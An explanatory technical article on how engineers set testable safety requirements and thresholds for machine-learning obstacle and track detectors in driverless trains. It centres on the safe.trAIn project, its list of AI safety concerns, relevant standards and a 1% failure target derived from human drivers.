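# Setting testable safety requirements and thresholds for machine learning components when their effect on the whole system is unclear

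## Why a safety target for a vehicle does not translate directly into a test score

In machine learning (ML), engineers fit a program to example data instead of writing out its rules. Makers of trains, aircraft and cars want to use ML for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising a person on a railway track in a camera image. Anything in a vehicle that can hurt people has to meet safety requirements, and a requirement is only useful if evidence can show whether the product meets it. A requirement for an ML component usually combines a metric, such as the share of people that a detector finds in a set of test images, with a threshold, the value that the metric must reach. Engineers can measure many such metrics, but they often cannot say how much a given value changes the chance of an accident, so they have no obvious place to set the threshold.

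Suppose a driverless regional train carries a camera and a trained obstacle detector. The detector finds 96 of every 100 people in the test images. The team corrects some labels in the training data and retrains the detector, and the new version finds 94. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the train has become less safe, because the score would be 94 whether the extra misses were people far off on a platform, whom the train was never going to hit, or people lying between the rails. It would also be 94 if a laser scanner next to the camera picked up everyone the detector now misses.

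### Hazards, safety cases and fault trees

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a train running towards a person without braking. Safety engineers list a system's hazards, estimate how likely and severe the consequences are, and write safety requirements that reduce each risk to a tolerable level. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) breaks this process into eight steps, from hazard analysis to certification. The process applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which the system should work, such as particular lines at up to 120 km/h, in rain but not in dense fog. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe in those conditions. An independent assessor checks the safety case before the train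 carries passengers.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes and is used to calculate the accident's probability from theirs. The probabilities multiply when several independent causes must all occur, and roughly add when any one cause is enough. Suppose a person is on the track once in 1,000 trips, the detection function fails on 4% of those occasions, and half of the people it fails to detect do not get clear in time. The probability of a collision is then 0.001 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.00002 per trip, or 20 collisions per million trips. If the function fails 6% of the time, there are 30 collisions per million trips.

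Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade how dependable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety equipment, uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that are rarely needed. PFD is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. SIL 1 requires a PFD below one in 10, SIL 2 below one in 100, SIL 3 below one in 1,000 and SIL 4 below one in 10,000. The level also determines how rigorous development must be.

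The 4% in the fault tree is the failure rate of a whole function per dangerous encounter on a real line, whereas the 4% of people that the detector missed is the error rate of one component per labelled object in a set of test images. If the two were the same quantity, the answer to the puzzle would be 50% more collisions.

### What the test scores measure

A true positive is an object that is present and that the detector reports. A false negative is an object that is present and that it misses, and a false positive is a report of something that is not there. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, give the usual formulas:

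- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

If 100 people are present and the detector finds 96 of them while raising 24 false alarms, recall is 96% and precision is 96/120, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 4%. A team can usually raise recall by making the detector respond to weaker evidence, but this also increases false alarms. If the detector finds 98 people and raises 98 false alarms, precision falls to 50%, and half of the train's braking is unnecessary.

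Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a reported box fits the true one. It is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and one is shifted 2 pixels to the side, they overlap in 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The test team picks the IoU cut-off for counting a reported box as a true positive. This box counts at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.75, so raising the cut-off lowers recall even though the detector hasn't changed.

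### Working down from the vehicle and up from the model

Engineers have approached the problem both top-down and bottom-up. In the top-down approach, they divide the target for the whole vehicle among its parts. Researchers at the University of York have written two linked guides for this. In SACE, the guide for a complete autonomous system, the team defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, writes system safety requirements and then splits these over successive levels of the design, so that the requirements at each level keep the intent of those above. In AMLAS, the guide for the ML component, the team turns the safety requirements assigned to that component into requirements on the model and the data. Hawkins, who helped write both guides, and Shahbeigi find that neither gives detailed guidance on how to write ML safety requirements, judge them, or show that they trace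 back to the system.

Working from the bottom up, engineers start with AI safety concerns, which are underlying issues specific to AI, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness, that may make a system less safe. They break each concern into sub-goals that fit the application, then write verifiable requirements for each sub-goal. For lack of robustness, a sub-goal might be that an obstacle detector still works in fog, and a requirement might be that its recall at 200 metres' visibility stays within three percentage points of its recall in clear weather. The German research project safe.trAIn used this approach for an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train.

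Zeller (2025), an engineer at Siemens, illustrates the problem with a slide in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote on the project of that name. The slide shows safety functions with their safety integrity levels (SILs), which are the same whether or not the train uses AI, and ML properties, metrics and thresholds. Zeller asks of the metrics, "Is this really 'evidence'?" and "For what?", and of the two groups together, "How does that match?" Developers have to answer this case by case, because the standards contain no generally accepted way for an AI function to fulfil a SIL.

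A team working down from the vehicle's safety target might require that the detection function fail on no more than one demand in 100, and working up from the component, it might require that no more than 0.5% of the training labels be wrong. The team can test both requirements but has no formula for deriving one from the other. Some metrics are even less directly related to accidents. Engineers in the project computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, and measured the overlap (IoU) between each map and the actual track. This gives an idea of whether the rails influence the model's output. Zeller presents the metric as a baseline for later work and a way to start a discussion, and notes that a related technique lacks clear guidelines for setting reasonable thresholds.

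Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem, since nobody can compute an accident rate from a code review either. Engineers accept the review as evidence because they can read the code and trace a requirement to the lines that implement it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, explains that this argument is weaker for ML because data rather than written instructions determine the component's behaviour, and because the learning algorithms are stochastic. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, the British safety consultancy Adelard expects it to be "challenging, if not impossible" to demonstrate that requirements on the training data and the algorithm are sufficient to meet the higher-level requirements.

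### Why the effect on the vehicle stays unclear

An overall score is an average, and the dangerous cases may be a tiny part of it. Suppose the test images show 1,000 people, 980 upright and 20 lying on the track. The old detector found 960 of them, 946 upright and 14 lying down. A new version finds 940, which could be 926 upright and 14 lying down, or 940 upright and none lying down. Its recall is 94% in both cases. Training can push a model towards the worse outcome, because learning algorithms normally minimise the average error over all the training data. The National Academies explain that these algorithms reach a low overall error by performing worse on rare cases. The National Academies' remedy is to divide the operating domain into scenarios and require much lower error rates where the harm would be more severe.

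This is sound advice, but someone has to choose a threshold and gather separate test data for every scenario. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people lying on the track, a team needs to test it on about 300 independent examples without a single miss. Scenarios that nobody has thought of will also have no threshold.

The same error can also be harmless in one place and fatal in another. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of missing a speed limit sign, which carries less risk on an empty highway than on a busy one. For a train, distance matters. If the train needs 700 metres to stop and a detector misses a person at 1,500 metres but finds them at 1,000, the early miss does no harm, although a test may count it in full. The type of object matters too. Zeller separates persons on the track, who are themselves at risk, from heavy obstacles such as rocks,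 trees and cars, which endanger the passengers. If recall is calculated over both groups together, a missed child and a missed boulder each count as one error, regardless of how many people either would kill. Shahbeigi and Hawkins treat recall as at best a partial indication of safety, because a high or low value does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation.

The software between the model and the brakes can reduce or amplify the effect of the model's errors. Suppose the camera takes five pictures of a person before the train has to brake, and the detector misses each time independently of the others. If one detection is enough to trigger braking, the train fails to brake only when the detector misses all five times. That happens about once in ten million encounters at 96% recall and about eight times in ten million at 94%, so the two-point drop in recall lowers the chance of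 braking by less than one in a million. If the designers instead require a detection in all five pictures, to avoid false alarms, the chance of braking falls by about eight points, from 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, with the old detector to 0.94⁵, or 73.4%, with the new one.

Both results assume that misses are independent, which is the weakest assumption in the example. A person in dark clothes under a dark bridge may be invisible in all five pictures, in which case the extra pictures hardly help. The safe.trAIn design combines cameras with laser scanners, and AI detectors with conventional ones, to make the misses less alike. This is a better safeguard than repeating the same detector. But Adelard warns that incomplete requirements or incorrect training data can cause several AI systems to fail together. The value of a second detector therefore depends on which errors the two share, which cannot be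 determined from their separate recall figures.

Data flaws are the furthest from the accident because they act only through the trained model. A wrong label changes the model's parameters, which changes some of its outputs, and a few of those may matter for safety on the track. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, the model's performance may barely change. If the same 2% consists of children whom the labellers overlooked behind fences, the model learns to treat a child behind a fence as background. Both data sets would meet a requirement that caps the share of wrong labels at 2%. Adelard judges it infeasible, with models this complex, to trace a deficiency in an input through to its effect on the outputs.

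A team can still test the effect of labelling errors by training one model on clean labels and another on dirty labels, then comparing them. But the order of the training data alone can change the resulting model significantly, as Adelard notes, so the team has to repeat the comparison many times. The result is a change in recall, which leaves all the difficulties of interpreting recall in place. The recall score may also be inaccurate, because people label the test images too and their mistakes affect it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average, though web pages are presumably harder to label than pedestrians.

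### How the lists of AI safety concerns grew

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, trace the term to a 2020 workshop paper by Willers, Sudholt, Raafatnia and Abrecht on deep learning in safety-critical perception tasks. Schwalbe and colleagues worked on safety arguments for perception in cars the same year, and Houben and colleagues published a broad survey of practical methods in 2022. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues published a list of root causes of AI risk, which safe.trAIn modified slightly to get 22 concerns for the train.

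The longer list of concerns mixes different kinds of problems. Inaccurate labels are a defect in the data, lack of robustness is a defect in the model, insufficient development documentation is a failing of the development team, and data drift is a change in the world after the train has entered service. Some of these have an obvious metric, but a team can assess documentation only by having someone competent read it.

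Zeller and Schnitzer regard such lists as a good starting point, comparable with established ways of identifying hazards, and tell teams to extend them where the application raises new concerns. They do not claim that any list is complete, and an argument that every listed concern is under control does not cover concerns missing from the list. Zeller and Schnitzer also concede that a team may be unable to work out how much a given concern, or one of its sub-goals, changes the safety of the whole train. The team then has to choose the threshold by expert judgement.

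### What standards and law ask for in late 2026

An engineer looking for a published test threshold will find little. The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for the document to give detailed requirements for reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It has clauses on "metrics, measurements and threshold design" and on the role of quantitative targets, but it concentrates on principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself. Zeller and Schnitzer also observe that it does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must fulfil.

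Railway standards give little guidance on machine learning (ML). According to Zeller and Schnitzer, EN 50126, the standard for the railway safety process, does not yet cover developing ML models. EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, describes the challenges of AI only in abstract terms, in Annex C.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies across industries. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, which the certification company Nemko notes is guidance and not binding. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. In *Artificial intelligence*, its entry for Part 1, the German standards body DIN describes these requirements as covering processes, methods and architectures, for use with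 the existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for aircraft systems that contain ML, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the supporting information and use cases expected in mid-2027.

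The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how they verified the model "at an appropriate level of performance". The appropriate level depends on the function and its risk.

EASA's proposal responds to the EU AI Act, the general European law on AI, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act affects aircraft, trains and cars mainly by amending each sector's laws so that regulators take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed rules. EASA identifies Article 108 as the link to aviation. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's own duties for high-risk systems to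 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The delay does not change the requirements. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and robustness but gives no figure for either, so others must work out what is appropriate for a detector on a train.

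## From 22 safety concerns to requirements for a driverless train

From January 2022 to March 2025, the safe.trAIn project worked on how a train manufacturer can set its own requirements for an AI obstacle detector and convince an assessor that those requirements are good enough. Its members included Siemens, two Fraunhofer research institutes and three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical products in Germany. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's method, which has the same name, and applies part of it to a camera-based track detector.

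Nobody can fully specify the surroundings of an open railway line, and a statistically convincing test of a neural network there would need impractically many samples. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore take the known weaknesses of AI one at a time and try to show that each is absent or under control.

### The four steps

1. A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and railway experts lists the AI safety concerns that apply. It starts from published lists, drops whatever is irrelevant (a project without synthetic data has no problems with synthetic data) and adds new concerns as they come up.
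2. The team breaks each concern into sub-goals that fit the application, and continues until a metric can give meaningful evidence. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure how well a detector copes with fog.
3. For each sub-goal, the team writes verifiable requirements, each with a yes-or-no answer.
4. The developers apply metrics throughout development and operation. If the component fails a requirement, they take a mitigation measure, such as correcting labels, and measure again until it passes.

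In the fourth step, developers who repeat the loop on the same test images gradually tune the detector to those images, so they need fresh test data for the final check.

Concerns arise at different stages of the life cycle, so the team keeps a table with one row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, metric and component. The table is much like the tables of recommended measures in IEC 61508, and a safety engineer can filter it for everything due before training starts.

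Some requirements have no metric. To address poor model design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that developers justify their choices and that at least n independent experts review and approve the reasons. The team sets n according to how critical the application is and how much the choices could affect safety. An auditor can easily check whether n experts have signed, but the value of their approval depends on their judgement.

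### What the track detector does

The track detector produces a mask that labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the manufacturer Siemens Mobility, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes how software combines the detected track with the camera's calibration data to build a three-dimensional map and work out the space that the train will pass through. Around that space, the software defines a danger zone, a warning zone and a wider observation zone. An object in the danger zone triggers an immediate safety reaction, while the system only keeps watching an object in the observation zone. A wrong mask can therefore put a person in the wrong zone even if a separate detector has found them.

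Schnitzer and colleagues measure the detector's performance with intersection over union (IoU), applied to masks instead of boxes. If the true track covers 10,000 pixels and the detector marks 9,500, of which 9,000 are correct, the two masks together cover 10,500 pixels and the IoU is 9,000/10,500, or 0.86. Schnitzer and colleagues reject precision and recall because a team would have to calculate them separately for each pixel. This is a weak reason, since all three metrics come from the same pixel counts. IoU has the advantage of penalising both missed track and falsely marked track, but a single score cannot show which occurred.

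In the formulas below, PI(model, data) is the performance indicator, which for this detector is the model's mean IoU on the data set.

### Inaccurate labels

The detector learns from images in which people or software have already marked the track. Because a network copes better with random labelling errors than with systematic ones, Schnitzer and colleagues aim to control the random errors and eliminate the systematic ones, with three sub-goals and five requirements:

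- The labelling process ensures accurate labels. The process has to follow established quality assurance guidelines, and the labelling staff have to take a test on the guidelines.
- The team has checked the accuracy of the labels, and its effect on the model, by experiment. A human inspector has to review more than x% of the labels, and the result of a sensitivity test has to stay within a limit ε₁.
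- The team detects inaccurate labels automatically and deals with them. It has to correct or remove every image whose estimated label accuracy is below v₁.

The guidelines matter because "track" is ambiguous. One person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole structure, including the sleepers, and a model trained on both learns from contradictory labels. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend separate roles for annotators and reviewers, and suggest starting from the labelling procedures of the image collections ImageNet and COCO.

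The sensitivity test turns the comparison of clean and dirty labels into a formula. The team deliberately corrupts the labels in a copy of an accurately labelled data set, trains model A on the original and model I on the copy, and runs both on a separate test set T with accurate labels. The requirement is:

|PI(A, T) − PI(I, T)| ≤ ε₁

If model A reaches a mean IoU of 0.91 and model I reaches 0.89, the difference is 0.02. The detector passes if ε₁ is 0.03 and fails if it is 0.01.

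The test is useful because the team controls the errors. It can shift every mask five pixels to the left in one experiment and roughen the edges at random in another, then compare the effects. The results could help the team decide how much annotator error to tolerate. However, the test covers only the errors the team thought to imitate, and it uses models A and I rather than the model on the train. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the conclusion carries over only if all three models share the same training setup, including the architecture and initial weights.

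The automatic check uses confident learning, which estimates how recorded labels relate to the true ones. The technique relies on a separate model, so its results depend on how good that model is. An image below the threshold v₁ goes back to a human or is removed from the data set; it does not fail the detector, as a violation of ε₁ would. Raising v₁ requires more labour but lets fewer errors through.

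Meller and colleagues report that Siemens turned these ideas into a detailed labelling process with manual inspection and automatic validation, and that Siemens Mobility still uses it. They do not say what share of the labels was wrong.

### Problems with synthetic data

Railway accidents are rare, so there are few real images of the situations in which an obstacle detector matters most. Developers supplement them with images from simulators or generative AI, or with altered photographs. A model may then do well on synthetic images but badly on real ones, a problem known as the reality gap. Because the images have so many dimensions, a pixel-by-pixel comparison of real and synthetic data is not feasible. Schnitzer and colleagues propose two sub-goals with one requirement each.

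Under the first sub-goal, the model's average performance on real and synthetic data has to be sufficiently similar:

|PI(M, real) − PI(M, synthetic)| ≤ ε₂

Here M is the track detector. This requirement limits only the difference between M's scores on the two data sets, so a model that scores 0.50 on both passes with a perfect result. The requirement needs to be paired with a minimum score. The average scores can also be equal when the model makes different mistakes on each data set, for instance if it fails in tunnels in the real data and at switches in the simulated data.

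Schnitzer and colleagues consider the comparison insufficient for a related reason, namely that the result depends heavily on which data sets the team uses. Their other sub-goal is that the model's "perception" of real and synthetic data is sufficiently similar. To check this, the team runs both sets of images through the network and records how strongly the neurons in chosen layers respond. These neuron activation patterns form one distribution for the real images and another for the synthetic ones. The requirement limits the distance Δ between them:

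Δ(P_real, P_synthetic) ≤ ε₃

Comparing activation distributions can reveal differences that have not yet affected the score. If the network responds quite differently to simulated and real rain, a good score in simulated rain is poor evidence of how it will perform in real rain. But the distance between two activation distributions is even harder to relate to accidents than IoU is. An engineer can at least picture a tenth of the track being lost, but nobody knows how many collisions correspond to a distance of 0.1.

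In both comparisons, the data sets must match in every other respect, such as the proportion of images with bad weather or objects on the rails. If half of the synthetic images show snow and only a tenth of the real ones do, the activation patterns will differ even if the simulator is perfect.

### Lack of robustness

A robust detector keeps its performance when circumstances change. Schnitzer and colleagues divide this concern into three sub-goals, each with one requirement.

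The first is an argument that robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates the input to deceive the model, is irrelevant for this train. A team with safety, AI and railway expertise must approve it. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude this robustness because the system's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and because researchers still disagree about the benefit of testing and hardening models against it. Only the first reason supports the exclusion, since doubts about the tests do not make an attack less likely. Meller and colleagues also write in their introduction that AI systems on railways must withstand attacks as well as disturbances. An assessor would have good reason to ask for the risk analysis.

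The second sub-goal covers natural conditions. From the operational design domain (ODD), the team derives a list of conditions that the detector has to withstand: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dust, droplets or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometrical changes to the image. It prepares a data set Dᵢ for each condition i and sets a minimum score vᵢ:

PI(M, Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

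Because each condition has its own minimum score, a good score in sunshine cannot make up for a bad one in fog. The minimum can differ between conditions, and Schnitzer and colleagues say it should reflect how likely and how severe each condition is, but they give no rule for calculating it from those two factors. The formula treats conditions separately, so a team that wants to check performance in rain at night with a dirty lens has to add that combination to the list.

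Real images are scarce for many of these conditions, so the team simulates the conditions by altering other images, for example by changing the brightness and contrast. That brings back the reality gap. If the team cannot show that its artificial fog resembles real fog, a good score in artificial fog is weak evidence of robustness, whatever the value of vᵢ.

The last sub-goal deals with conditions missing from the list. The team searches for unknown circumstances that degrade the detector, a step Schnitzer and colleagues call counterfactual analysis, and collects examples in a data set C. The requirement is PI(M, C) ≥ v₂. A good result is stronger evidence if the team searched thoroughly, but the formula doesn't measure how thorough the search was.

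### Symbols in place of thresholds

Three of the ten requirements in these examples depend, respectively, on a review of the labelling guidelines, a test of the annotators' knowledge and an argument for excluding adversarial attacks. The other seven each contain a number that somebody has to choose, which Schnitzer and colleagues give as a symbol without a value. Two of these numbers, x and v₁, set how much checking and correcting the team does, and the other five determine whether the model passes.

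Schnitzer and colleagues deliberately left the threshold values open. They write that when a metric describes only one component, its effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear, and that fixed thresholds for every metric could lead to wrong conclusions and "a false sense of confidence in the safety argument".

Suppose, for example, that the true track covers 10,000 pixels of an image, and detectors A and B each find 9,000 of them and mark nothing else. Both have an IoU of 0.90. Detector A misses 1,000 pixels at the ends of the sleepers just in front of the train. Detector B misses 800 pixels there and the 200 pixels that make up all the track between 400 and 600 metres ahead, where a person is standing. With detector A, the person is in the danger zone and the train brakes. With detector B, the software has no track at that distance to draw a danger zone around, so it may treat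 the person as a bystander.

If the minimum IoU is 0.85, both detectors pass. A third detector, C, that misses 2,000 pixels at the ends of nearby sleepers but finds all of the distant track scores 0.80 and fails, although it is safer than B. The label sensitivity test can also miss the danger. If A learned from accurate labels and B from inaccurate ones, their scores on this image are equal, so the test detects no harm from the labels however small ε₁ is.

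The team could catch this error by scoring distant track separately. The error might be harmless, because the safe.trAIn design includes a digital map of the line that could supply the missing information.

As a remedy, Schnitzer and colleagues want safety, AI and railway experts to jointly evaluate the evidence for each component and document in the safety case why that evidence is adequate. This is reasonable, but the requirements still need numbers. A detector cannot fail a requirement whose limit is ε₁ until somebody gives ε₁ a value. The formulas also require the team to define thresholds in advance. This is right, because a team that first sees a difference of 0.04 can always decide that 0.05 is acceptable. Schnitzer and colleagues expect further applications of the method to show how to choose the values.

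### What the project measured

Meller and colleagues list the 20 metrics the project implemented: seven for model performance, four for robustness, six for explainability and transparency, and three for data quality. Several relate directly to the track detector's requirements. The ECS metric compares pairs of data points and picks out those with similar inputs but very different outputs, which may be outliers or have inconsistent labels. Another, Regional Max SHLQI², reduces the local complexity of a data set to a curve, so engineers can compare real and simulated data.

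Even 20 metrics may not be enough. *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr*, Fraunhofer's final report on the project, notes that there is no established way to judge whether a set of metrics covers a property such as explainability. The partners considered checking the metrics against the safety case, but that requires the safety case to be complete already. They also considered checking them against standards, but these turned out to be too abstract. Some metrics also overlap, and the partners often could not say by how much.

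Edge Case Research supplied a tool that generates validation reports automatically and lets engineers enter a threshold for each metric. The partners tried it on the track detector and on a component that fuses sensor data. Meller and colleagues do not report the thresholds. According to Fraunhofer, the project had not defined thresholds for the metrics, so its researchers could assess only qualitatively what each metric contributed to the safety case. They expect a quantitative assessment to become possible once someone derives thresholds, or safety targets for a real system.

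This also limits automation. The project built a development pipeline that repeats the tests and updates the safety case whenever the developers change the model or the data. A computer can approve a retrained model only if the thresholds are numbers. Without numerical thresholds, people have to review the results each time. Some metrics need people anyway, such as one Zeller and Schnitzer mention that produces three-dimensional histograms for experts to interpret.

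Fraunhofer does give figures for another component, the person detector. Its researchers ran a development version on RailSem19, a public collection of railway images. The detector found 849 of 4,995 pedestrians (17%) and raised 69 false alarms, for a precision of 92%. In some images it found one person but missed another standing next to them.

The 17% is not an estimate of how often the train would miss someone on the track. Many of the pedestrians were small in the image or in crowded streets, and Fraunhofer stresses that the metric should separate people at risk from people far from the rails. The project's own recordings contained only two people, so they could not provide such an estimate either.

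The researchers needed a minimum size to decide which misses counted. They assumed that the detector should not miss a person 36 pixels tall but may miss people under 30 pixels. Fraunhofer does not derive these thresholds from braking distances. It says that safety and AI experts have to discuss the limit, and that small or distant people can matter for safety too.

A person's height in pixels depends on the distance and the camera. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person appears 90 pixels tall at 100 metres and therefore 30 pixels tall at 300 metres. If the train needs 700 metres to stop, it has to detect the person at a height of only 13 pixels, so a 30-pixel limit would leave out the misses that lead to a collision. The same limit might be safe with a longer lens, which would make the person appear larger.

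The researchers used these results for a metric called visual inspection coverage, which measures how thoroughly experts have searched for weaknesses. It is the number of hours they have spent examining the model divided by the number they expected to need. If they find an unacceptable weakness, the value drops to zero, as it did for the person detector. This metric provides the measure of effort that the counterfactual requirement lacks, but someone still has to estimate how many hours are enough and decide which weaknesses are unacceptable.

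### Which concerns the project could address

Zeller and Schnitzer name methods or documents that can show sufficient mitigation for 17 of the 22 concerns. The project could not demonstrate mitigation for four others, and Zeller and Schnitzer consider the remaining one irrelevant.

| Concerns, with their numbers in the project's list | Evidence or outcome |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD (1) | A process for defining and maintaining the ODD |
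| Inadequate planning of performance requirements (2), insufficient development documentation (3), untrustworthy data source (6), missing data understanding (7), poor model design choices (13) | Reviews and documentation |
| Inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders (4) | Records of the whole life cycle and a user manual |
| AI-related hardware issues (5) | Tests on the target hardware, including computing time |
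| Discriminative data bias (8), inaccurate data labels (9), insufficient data representation (10), inappropriate data splitting (11) | Data quality methods, some of them from the project |
| Over- and underfitting (14), lack of explainability (15), lack of robustness (17) | Training curves, performance analyses, explainability evaluations and robustness tests |
| Integration issues (19) | Established practice for safety-critical software |
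| Operational data issues (20) | Trials on test tracks, or on trains in service without control of the train |
| Problems with synthetic data (12), unreliability in corner cases (16), uncertainty concerns (18), data drift (21) | Mitigation not demonstrated |
| Concept drift (22) | Judged irrelevant |

The count of 17 means only that suitable methods exist, not that a finished detector passed 17 sets of requirements. The robustness entry is especially doubtful, because robustness tests often rely on altered images and the project could not show that synthetic images are realistic enough. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the concerns differ in importance, so leaving corner cases open may matter more than closing five concerns with reviews and documents.

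The four open concerns are open for different reasons. For synthetic data, the partners had metrics and a theoretical argument, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently shows that the problem is absent. Methods exist for detecting data drift, such as a new type of noise barrier appearing along the line, but the project had not applied them to the train.

Corner cases are rare or extreme situations within the ODD. To show that the detector handles them, a team first has to find them, and in operation the train also needs a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike its training data. Fraunhofer developed a method that flags objects outside the classes defined for the ODD. In images of the project's test site, it flagged a person, a car and a shopping trolley on the track. It also flagged a small signal between two tracks, which Fraunhofer counts as a correct result because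 the signal was not in the defined classes. But a train that braked for every such signal would be of little use, and Meller and colleagues say it is difficult to separate real obstacles from unfamiliar background objects.

Accounts from the safe.trAIn project differ on whether it addressed uncertainty. Zeller and Schnitzer write that it did not, whereas Meller and colleagues describe handling uncertainty as a core principle of the architecture, which passes confidence estimates from the sensors through to the fused result. The accounts may differ because passing on an estimate is easier than showing that it is right. Zeller and Schnitzer ask for evidence that the developers have sufficiently reduced several kinds of uncertainty, and for reliable monitoring in operation.

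Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because the obstacles will not change much, and note that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. Their argument is convincing for people but less so for objects. Under the safe.trAIn requirements, the operator draws up one list of objects the train must react to and another of objects it may ignore. If the operator moves an object from one list to the other, the right reaction to the same image changes. The model can stay unchanged only if separate software applies the lists.

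### What the assessors concluded

The TÜV companies examined the safety case and wrote a concept assessment of how the developers had shown, or would later show, that the AI functions are suitable. According to Meller and colleagues, the companies found the validation approaches and general procedure plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system is still a prototype. The assessors did not certify a detector, and a complete safety case was never a goal of the project.

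The verdict is encouraging for the structure of the argument, but it does not help set the thresholds. The TÜV companies were also partners in the project, so their assessment was not the independent one a train needs before it carries passengers. Meller and colleagues present their work as a framework for a future assessment under EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases. They add that a safety case for AI has to accept more uncertainty and use relative instead of absolute evidence.

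### Gaps in the list and in the sub-goals

Schnitzer and colleagues let teams extend the list in case it misses a concern, but a team has no way of knowing when to stop adding to it. The partners seem to have changed the list along the way, since Fraunhofer's report numbers data drift as 23 and the published list has only 22 entries.

The sub-goals can be incomplete too. Suppose the labelling guideline requires annotators to mark only the straight track at a switch and omit the diverging track. The annotators know the guideline by heart and follow it, and the inspectors approve their work because they use the same guideline. Confident learning may find nothing suspicious because the labels are consistent. The sensitivity test also misses the mistake because its "accurate" labels contain it. The detector can meet all five labelling requirements and still lose the track whenever the train takes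 the diverging route. Schnitzer and colleagues most want to eliminate systematic errors like this one.

They accept that information can get lost when a team breaks a concern into sub-goals. They reply that every safety case that works from general claims down to specific ones has this problem, and that detailed general guidance would be impractical because so much depends on the application. They also do not claim that the metrics in their examples are enough to show that the three concerns are absent. The comparison with other safety cases is fair, but engineers can use decades of accident reports to find gaps in an argument about brakes, and they have no comparable record for track detectors.

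A team that meets every requirement still does not know how likely the train is to harm someone. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the method as one part of a larger safety case. In safe.trAIn, the other parts included varied sensors and detectors, tests of the complete system and monitoring in operation. The partners reported the precision and recall of the complete system in one validation report and the AI safety concerns in separate reports on the components. The target for the complete function, failure on no more than 1% of demands, did not come from the list of concerns.

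## A 1% failure target taken from human train drivers

The safe.trAIn partners set one firm safety target: the complete detection function may fail in no more than 1% of the encounters in which the train needs it. They chose this probability of failure on demand (PFD) mainly by requiring the machine to fail no more often than a human driver.

### Comparison with a reference system

A developer who wants approval for a driverless main-line train in Europe has to follow Regulation (EU) 402/2013, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, or CSM-RA. It offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The developer can apply recognised codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The existing system is called the reference system, and the regulation sets four conditions for it:

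- It has proved in use to be acceptably safe and would still qualify for approval.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the reference system. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority. They point out that the regulation requires similar rather than identical functions and interfaces, and report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. If the inputs are not similar, the developer must still show at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. The safe.trAIn design adds laser scanners, which have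 no human counterpart, so an assessor might not accept the comparison with a driver as sufficient evidence.

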